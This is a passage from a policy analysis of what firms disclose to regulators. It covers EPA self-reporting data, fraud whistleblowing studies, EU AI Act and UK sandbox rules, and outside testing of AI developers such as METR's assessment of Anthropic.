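- corrects it within 60 days, takes steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperates with the EPA.

A company that finds the violation in some other way but meets the remaining conditions gets a 75% reduction. The policy does not cover repeated violations or those that have caused or may cause serious harm. The company must still pay back what it saved.

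The EPA cited the number of companies using the policy as proof of its success. By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) used the files of 137 completed cases from 1994 to 1999 to compare about 3,400 disclosed violations with more than 20,000 that the EPA had pursued through ordinary enforcement over the same years.

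| Type of violation | Self-reported | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

Companies disclosed about 3,100 reporting and record-keeping violations to the EPA, slightly more than the roughly 2,800 that ordinary enforcement found among violations whose type was recorded. They disclosed fewer than 300 violations of other kinds, while ordinary enforcement found nearly 14,000. Self-reports thus supplied about half of the known paperwork violations and 2% of the rest.

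Paperwork makes up most of the violations even when three large cases, which account for 1,493 of the 3,400, are left out. In one of these cases, the telephone company GTE had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. Even if every violation in the three cases concerned paperwork, paperwork would still make up about 85% of the rest.

Paperwork violations can be serious. A firefighter entering a burning warehouse, for example, needs to know what chemicals are inside. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore used the average fine per violation, before any discount for self-reporting, as a rough measure of severity. The average was $5,674 for self-reported violations, $17,800 for those the EPA settled through its own administrative process and $527,236 for those it took to court. The difference also appeared within most areas of the law.

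| Area of law | Share of self-reported violations | Share of administrative violations | Average fine, self-reported | Average fine, administrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning and chemical reporting | 72.2% | 10.6% | $6,825 | $13,847 |
| Hazardous waste | 9.4% | 13.3% | $468 | $20,537 |
| Toxic substances | 6.8% | 8.0% | $9,672 | $40,522 |
| Water pollution | 6.6% | 26.3% | $1,320 | $12,912 |
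| Pesticides | 4.7% | 8.0% | $5,000 | $10,055 |

Air pollution was the exception, with a higher average fine for self-reported violations, but it had only four of them with a usable fine.

The violations that the EPA finds itself are not a representative sample either, so the true mix of violations is unknown. Pfaff and Sanchirico treat them as a record of where the agency directs its effort. If officials care more about smoke than about missing forms, they will find a smaller share of the missing forms. So the two columns differ partly because companies hold back serious violations and partly because officials seldom look for minor ones.

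### Why companies reported small things

Pfaff and Sanchirico's best explanation concerns the structure of the fine. Let F be the full fine, x the share of it that is the gravity component, and p the chance that the EPA would find the violation without help. A company that reports pays only the part that the policy does not forgive, F × (1 − x). A company that keeps quiet expects to pay p × F on average. Reporting is cheaper when

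x > 1 − p

Whether a company gains by reporting a violation depends on the chance of discovery and the gravity component's share of the fine, not on the fine's size. If the EPA has a 10% chance of finding the violation, the company gains by reporting only when the gravity component is more than 90% of the fine. GTE had saved $52,264 by not sending in its forms, and the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. It would have gained by reporting even if the chance of discovery had been 3%. For a factory that had avoided buying filters, half the fine might be for the money it had saved, and it would gain by reporting only if it thought discovery more likely than not.

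They also considered whether companies confess to small violations to distract the EPA from bigger ones or to earn lighter scrutiny, but their conversations with EPA staff did not settle the matter. Missing forms may be cheaper to find than leaks. Disclosing a leak may also allow people it harmed to sue, while disclosing a missing form that has since been filed generally doesn't expose the company to such claims. The policy's rules probably contribute too, because they exclude violations that may cause serious harm.

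Some of the missing reports may do no damage, because a company that repairs a leak without telling anyone still benefits the river. The EPA cannot count these repairs, so its records could understate how much the policy encourages companies to check themselves.

A company using the Audit Policy admits to having broken a rule, while a firm using an advice service usually asks about an unclear rule and a product it has not launched. The firm seeking advice may be franker because it has less to confess. But a firm already selling a faulty product must still weigh the cost of repairs, which a waived fine does not cover. The Audit Policy results support the prediction that firms will volunteer problems that are cheap to fix and say less about expensive ones. Those results come from thousands of violations, whereas the sandbox studies cover a few dozen firms.

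### Whether inspections prompt confessions

According to the theory of rewarded self-reporting, companies confess only if they fear being caught. In 2008, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who have studied the Audit Policy, reported support for this among facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that a facility was more likely to disclose a violation if it had recently faced one of several enforcement measures, or if it had immunity from prosecution for what it disclosed.

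In contrast, *Corporate self-policing and the environment* finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. It compares all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that did not use it but were found to have broken an environmental law in the same period. Larger companies were more likely to use the policy, and they mostly reported paperwork violations.

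The choice of comparison group may explain the disagreement. Every company in the second group was already known to the authorities for a violation, so many had probably been inspected. That would make it hard to show that inspections distinguish companies that confess from those that do not. Short and Toffel's result deserves more weight because their sample of regulated facilities includes some with no known violation, which suits the question better.

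In a later paper, they studied what happened after companies disclosed violations. Regulators shifted enforcement effort away from these companies, which is the reward that Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected some companies of seeking. But the companies also improved their compliance and environmental performance, so on average the lighter treatment seemed justified. Compliance records alone would be weak evidence of improvement, because fewer inspections lead to fewer recorded violations whether or not a company has changed. The improvement in environmental performance is more convincing. However, the companies that disclosed violations may have been those already planning to do better.

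Together with Pfaff and Sanchirico's figures, this suggests that a company can report only small violations and still be improving. Likewise, a sandbox participant that raises only moderate risks may be a careful firm. Its willingness to come forward is some evidence of how it generally behaves, but a regulator could not safely conclude from it that the firm has no larger problem.

The findings about enforcement apply less directly to sandboxes. A company that has just been inspected knows which violations the inspector might find next time, but a firm with a new product may not know whether it is breaking any rule. None of Fahy's interviewees gave the FCA's toughness as a reason to apply.

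### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Regulators miss fraud even when they choose whom to examine. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 cases of alleged fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Journalists exposed 13%, as did regulators outside the financial markets, such as industry regulators. Auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency responsible for policing this kind of fraud, exposed 7%.

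The two groups of regulators together found about a fifth of the cases. The study covers only discovered frauds, so it cannot show what share of all frauds regulators catch. It also concerns large listed companies that deceived investors. A young firm with a risky chatbot has no analysts or short sellers studying its accounts, so a fault in its product may go undiscovered for longer.

Money affected who spoke up. Under American law, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive part of the sum recovered, which matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed.

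The percentages themselves do not apply to sandboxes, because fraud is deliberate and many of the faults that matter to a sandbox are honest mistakes. Employees are probably important in both cases, though. When an automated advice app fails people with irregular incomes, the engineers may know long before the managers who deal with the FCA. An application form goes to the managers, but the ICO's auditors also interviewed technical staff. That gave them a better chance of hearing about such a fault, provided the engineers felt able to mention it in front of their employer.

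## Which scheme rules change what firms reveal

Regulators can audit only a few firms, so they will continue to rely partly on those that come forward, but they can change the terms for doing so. Some terms are already in force, while others exist only in drafts and proposals. No regulator appears to have run the same scheme with and without a particular rule and compared what firms disclosed. The closest evidence is the record of American companies that reported their own environmental violations.

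### Protection from fines

Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, a firm in a regulatory sandbox must agree a plan with the national authority for developing and testing its AI system (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as amended in 2026). If the firm keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, no authority may fine it for breaching the Act. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped to supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance.

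The firm remains liable for any damage that its tests cause to others. It must also reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that comes to light. If it cannot, the authority can suspend the testing or the firm's participation.

Immunity should encourage a firm to admit a violation if staying silent would leave it worse off. But the fine is a minor part of what a small company risks by staying silent. For small firms, Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps fines for most breaches by AI providers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000 for such a breach.

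Suppose that this start-up discovers a fault that would cost €50,000 to repair, and thinks the authority has a 10% chance of finding it unaided. Let R be the cost of repair, F the fine, p the chance of discovery, and D the compensation the firm expects to pay its customers if it leaves the fault alone. Silence costs the firm p × (F + R) + D on average. Telling the authority costs R, because the firm must then repair the fault. The firm gains by speaking if

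D + p × F > (1 − p) × R

The right-hand side is €45,000, and the fine adds only €6,000 to the left, so the firm will disclose the fault only if it expects to pay more than €39,000 in compensation. With these invented figures, the liability that Article 57 preserves encourages honesty more than the immunity it grants. The firm could also repair the fault without telling the authority.

A company with a turnover of €1 billion faces a maximum fine of €30 million, so immunity is worth much more to it than to a small firm. But small firms have priority in the AI Act's sandboxes, and larger ones may have to pay a fee.

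The inequality assumes that a firm loses its immunity by staying silent. Article 57 does not clearly establish this. Its protection requires the firm to keep to the plan and follow guidance, but does not expressly require it to disclose what it knows. A firm that hid a fault but did everything the authority asked might still claim the protection. The authority could reply that the firm had not acted in good faith, but the question is untested.

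The ICO's sandbox terms explicitly address firms that withhold information. A participant that inadvertently breaks data protection law will not face immediate enforcement. The ICO considers enforcement unlikely to be appropriate if the firm tried to identify and reduce risks, reported any actual or potential breach immediately, acted on the ICO's advice, stopped the processing and dealt with the ICO's concerns promptly. Enforcement becomes more likely if the firm withheld information that would have made a material difference to the ICO's assessment. The ICO can also expel a participant that consciously withholds something it should have disclosed.

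These terms could help with both kinds of risk. They give a firm a reason to look for problems it has not noticed, and more to lose by hiding a known fault if it thinks the ICO might find out. Nobody has measured whether participants disclose more because of them. The ICO warns participants that its advice is not an audit and will not identify every risk, even when its staff raise issues the firm has not mentioned.

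Evidence from American environmental regulation suggests that protection works best for problems firms can admit with little consequence, such as missing forms. Under the AI Act's immunity, firms may similarly disclose missing documents more readily than a fault that would force them to abandon a product.

### Whether firms will come to the European sandboxes

Firms may not find immunity attractive enough to apply. Deirdre Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that firms may worry about confidentiality. She adds that the sandboxes cannot relax the rules during a project or give participants a presumption of conformity at the end. A presumption of conformity means that authorities treat a system as complying with the Act unless they have evidence that it does not. Companies can obtain one without showing an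 unfinished product to a regulator by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU recognises for this purpose.

The first concern matters most for withheld risks. A company that fears losing control of its information can stay away, or apply and say little. The lack of a presumption matters less than it might, because Article 57 requires inspectors and certifiers to take exit reports "positively into account" to speed up product assessments. The standards are also late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. Until they are ready, a sandbox may be one of the few places where a firm can learn what the Act requires of it.

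The same law moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The Commission took comments on a draft of the detailed rules until 13 January 2026 and had not adopted it by April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026). The Commission has since issued the rules as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, which Europalov reprinted.

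The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) would have admitted only AI systems that were not yet on the market or were about to change substantially. A company with an undetected fault in a product already in use would therefore not normally have qualified. The selection criteria included the firm's need for help, how innovative its system was, and how much authorities could learn that would be useful elsewhere. Unlike the FCA's criteria, they did not reward applicants for having already considered the risks, so firms would have had less reason to present only the problems they had solved.

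Ahern also warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which firms choose whichever national sandbox suits them best, and the Parliamentary Research Service warns that AI providers might pick less strict ones. According to the European Commission's *Article 58* page, which gives the text from before the 2026 amendments, participation in one country's sandbox must carry the same legal effects across the EU. A company with something to hide could therefore benefit from applying where officials are least likely to find it.

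Differences in expertise could make this easier. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* that authorities' technical expertise in assessing AI is limited or absent, depending on the country, and that most AI companies struggle to work out which tests they need. They built a tool with a catalogue of tests that helps users match each legal requirement to suitable measurements, run the tests and view the results together.

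Such a tool could help reveal risks the company hasn't noticed, because an official could propose a test the company had not considered. It would do less to reveal risks the company is withholding if the company supplied the data and could run the tests privately beforehand. The team has not yet evaluated the tool, so its effect on real projects is unknown.

### Duties that apply whether or not a firm asks

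Sandboxes are only one of the AI Act's sources of information, as Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARLA*, a proposal for organising what regulators learn from the Act. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must monitor their products after release and report serious incidents. Authorities also check products already on sale (market surveillance).

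Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include physical harm and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty can reveal a risk that nobody noticed before release, but only after it has caused harm. It also makes concealment unlawful, even for firms that would never join a voluntary scheme.

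The duty to report depends on the provider recognising the incident. If a recruitment tool marks down older applicants, each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, and a provider that has never compared results by age won't know there is anything to report. The ICO's compulsory consultations have the same weakness.

Market surveillance avoids this weakness because officials choose which products to examine. The July 2026 law made the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI embedded in very large online platforms. The office can request information and carry out on-site inspections. If a national authority asks it to act on one of these systems, the office must say within four months whether it will.

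The Act also gives authorities a way to find some of the firms that Allen says sandboxes miss. A provider may conclude that its product is in a high-risk field but poses no significant risk, and so is exempt from the high-risk rules. It must still register the product in an EU database and document its reasoning, which authorities can demand to see. The 2026 law simplified the database entry but still requires it. Inspectors will have a list of companies that say the high-risk rules do not apply to them, although it will not include companies that never considered the question.

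These duties have little record so far. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated. The EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test in October 2026, over incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

The sandboxes and the inspectors will also share information. Under the draft implementing rules, inspectors examining a product after its release could ask the sandbox authority for more than the exit report. This would help them catch a firm that described its product differently to the sandbox and to the inspectors. It could also make a cautious firm say less in the sandbox, since anything it told its adviser might later reach an inspector.

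### Themes chosen by the regulator

A regulator can try to correct for what firms leave out by choosing the subjects itself. The ICO's *Our current areas of focus for the Regulatory Sandbox* lists 15 technologies, including genomics, drones, devices that read brain activity and AI personalised to its user. A project outside the list needs evidence that it is exceptionally innovative. The ICO says that it and its partner regulators have also launched a joint Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first subject is agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

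These themes affect who applies more than what applicants say. On its first call with a promising applicant, the ICO asks which areas or challenges the organisation would like help with. A drone company could ask about filming people in their gardens and never mention how long it keeps the footage. The list of themes also favours new technology, whereas the ICO's audits found widespread failings in ordinary school software. Choosing a technology as a theme therefore does little to reveal risks that firms haven't noticed, unless officials also ask their own questions, and does nothing to reveal risks that firms withhold.

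The FCA's plan to test firms in groups goes further, because the regulator could ask several firms the same questions. If three stablecoin companies describe what happens when many customers want their money back at once and a fourth says nothing, an official will notice. The fourth company's silence would then count against it, as in the unravelling argument.

In AI Live Testing, the FCA and Advai monitor firms' tools with real customers, so they may see a problem that neither the firm nor the FCA had thought to ask about. A firm would also find it harder to conceal a fault that affected results during the trial. The first group included NatWest, Santander and other established firms, which the FCA's main sandbox seldom attracts.

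Observers can still miss a fault if they measure the wrong thing. An automated advice tool might give good recommendations on average but poor ones to customers with irregular incomes, and observers would notice only if someone analysed those customers separately. Firms also choose which tools to enter. A bank with ten AI systems can enter the one it trusts most without showing the FCA one it doubts. The FCA does not appear to have published results on whether the monitoring has found faults that firms had missed or concealed.

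### Permission to break a rule

A firm that asks for a waiver, as the Canadian crypto platforms did, has to name the rule that its product would break. Waivers could therefore reveal legal conflicts that a firm knows about but would otherwise keep to itself. But a company has no reason to ask for a waiver if it does not know it is breaking a rule, as with the recruitment companies that created sensitive data by guessing people's ethnicity.

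In January 2026 the ICO (2026) reported that it had secured government funding to study time-limited exemptions from data protection law, which it cannot currently grant. Its findings followed in July. According to UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox*, existing sandboxes have trouble with tests that use live personal data and push the limits of data protection principles, and with problems that require several regulators to balance risks. The ICO concluded that a sandbox with legal exemptions, or "statutory regulatory sandbox", was feasible. To create one, the government would have to change the law, protect the ICO's independence and safeguard people's rights.

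Demand would be low. *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the ICO's estimate that about 36 organisations could use the scheme through 2040. If one participant in 20 had a certain fault, and officials always recognised it, they would have an 84% chance of seeing it at least once in 36 projects. In a year with three projects, the chance would be 14%. Such a scheme could still be worthwhile for a few valuable products, but the ICO would be slow to learn about faults across an industry. MLex (2026) reports that the ICO also plans to speed up its existing sandbox work and make it clearer.

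In October 2025 the UK government proposed the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox that could temporarily relax rules for AI products in several industries. UKTN describes the ICO's report as a contribution to the government's thinking on the lab and on a planned Regulating for Growth Bill. By July 2026, neither the lab nor the bill had given a firm an exemption. One advantage of the lab for disclosure is that a firm could explain a product once to several regulators, and each might notice a risk that the others would miss.

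Some American states already relax rules for AI companies. Utah negotiates an agreement with each participating company that can reduce fines and allow time to correct a violation before penalties apply. Utah required Doctronic to have doctors check its prescription decisions. These checks produced evidence on how it prescribes, but it took outside researchers to show how easily its public chatbot could be manipulated.

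The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, allows companies to test AI systems for up to 36 months. The attorney general cannot prosecute a participant for breaking a rule the state has waived for the test, although the Act's own prohibitions still apply. Participants must report every quarter on performance, how they are reducing risks, and feedback from consumers and other people affected. This feedback may include problems the company had not noticed, but the company compiles the report and could leave out an awkward complaint.

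The Texas law also encourages companies to look for their own violations. A company can defend itself against a claim under the Act, inside or outside the sandbox, by showing that it discovered the violation through its own testing, including simulated attacks. This defense addresses the problem in Polinsky and Shavell's model that a firm may prefer not to know, because testing makes the firm legally safer. The law is too new to show whether companies now test more.

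On 4 December 2026, EU member states also agreed common principles for sandboxes in which firms could receive temporary relief from specific legal requirements (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The principles are a recommendation. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the Commission's September proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If so, a firm's admission that a rule does not suit its product would be useful to lawmakers as well as to the firm.

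Lawmakers can also remove an obstacle for everyone. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The July 2026 law extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other kinds of AI, where the data is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. The change eases the kind of conflict between fairness and privacy that NAV faced in Norway and makes unnoticed bias easier to find, but it does not require organisations to check for bias.

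### Who controls the exit report

Exit reports can alert other firms to risks they have not noticed. But a participant may say less if it knows that competitors and customers will read the report, and regulators have settled this conflict in different ways.

| Scheme | Who writes the report | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | The firm | The FCA keeps it confidential unless the firm consents or the law requires disclosure |
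| ICO sandbox | The ICO | The ICO |
| Datatilsynet sandbox | Mainly Datatilsynet | Datatilsynet; applicants accept publication as a condition of entry |
| AI Act sandboxes | The national authority | The authority and the firm must both agree |

The ICO consults the firm on the report, but its terms give it the final say on contents and timing, so Meta could not stop the ICO from publishing conclusions that Meta disliked. The ICO can also use confidential information in its public guidance if it anonymises it, which lets it warn other companies without exposing the one that raised the problem. Anonymity is harder to protect in a small scheme, where readers may be able to guess which of four participants had the fault.

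Under Article 57, even the Commission needs the firm's agreement to see an exit report. This rule should make firms less afraid to speak, but it could distort what everyone else learns. Suppose that 100 projects finish and 30 of them have an unsolved problem. If firms agree to publish 90% of the reports on successful projects and 20% of the others, readers will see 63 successes and 6 problems, which is a problem rate of 9% instead of the true 30%.

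Readers could allow for this if they knew which firms had refused to publish, as Grossman's buyer allows for a box without a label. Article 57 does not require authorities to name those firms. Authorities must publish their annual reports or extracts from them, and the full reports must cover incidents and lessons learned. Under the draft implementing rules, an authority could also publish key findings without the firm's agreement if it left out confidential information.

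The draft presumed that information could be published unless the firm had marked it confidential in the plan it agreed at the start. The firm cannot know at that stage what the tests will find, so it may mark too little and regret it, or mark nearly everything to protect itself.

Publishing reports also serves little purpose if they omit failures. Buscemi and colleagues argue that schemes should set their aims in advance, keep negative results and report in comparable forms. An authority could record in each exit report which risks the firm raised and which the officials added. Officials should have this information, since Article 57 requires authorities to guide projects to help identify risks, but the draft did not require exit reports to include it.

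### Outside testers with voluntary access

Some AI companies let outsiders examine their products before release. In June 2026 an American executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days beforehand. Officials could then run their own tests and might find dangers the company had missed or not mentioned, but access alone would not show them what the company already knew.

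The framework is less voluntary than its name suggests. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government may now block the product of a developer that refuses access, so developers have more reason to cooperate than firms offered an ordinary sandbox.

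Outsiders cannot judge whether the framework leads firms to reveal more, because the administration was refusing to release information about it in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). If officials have found serious risks, other developers and the public cannot learn from those findings unless they are released.

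Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, a different kind of access by sharing internal data so that METR could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to understand each new model. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

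Anthropic had disclosed the acceleration in the risk report it published in August, as Upstart had disclosed the danger of discrimination. METR, an outsider with access to the data, said in a separate review that the report understated the acceleration. METR's work does not show whether Anthropic had underestimated it in good faith or played it down.

Anthropic also redacted from public view most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. This is plausible, since evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. METR could still base its conclusion on the full evidence, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

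Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement came five days after METR's assessment, but the timing alone does not show that METR prompted it.

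This is the clearest case of an outside tester with voluntary access correcting a company's published account of its own risk. But it is a single case, and Anthropic chose to let METR in. A company with more to hide could refuse, and METR could not compel it.
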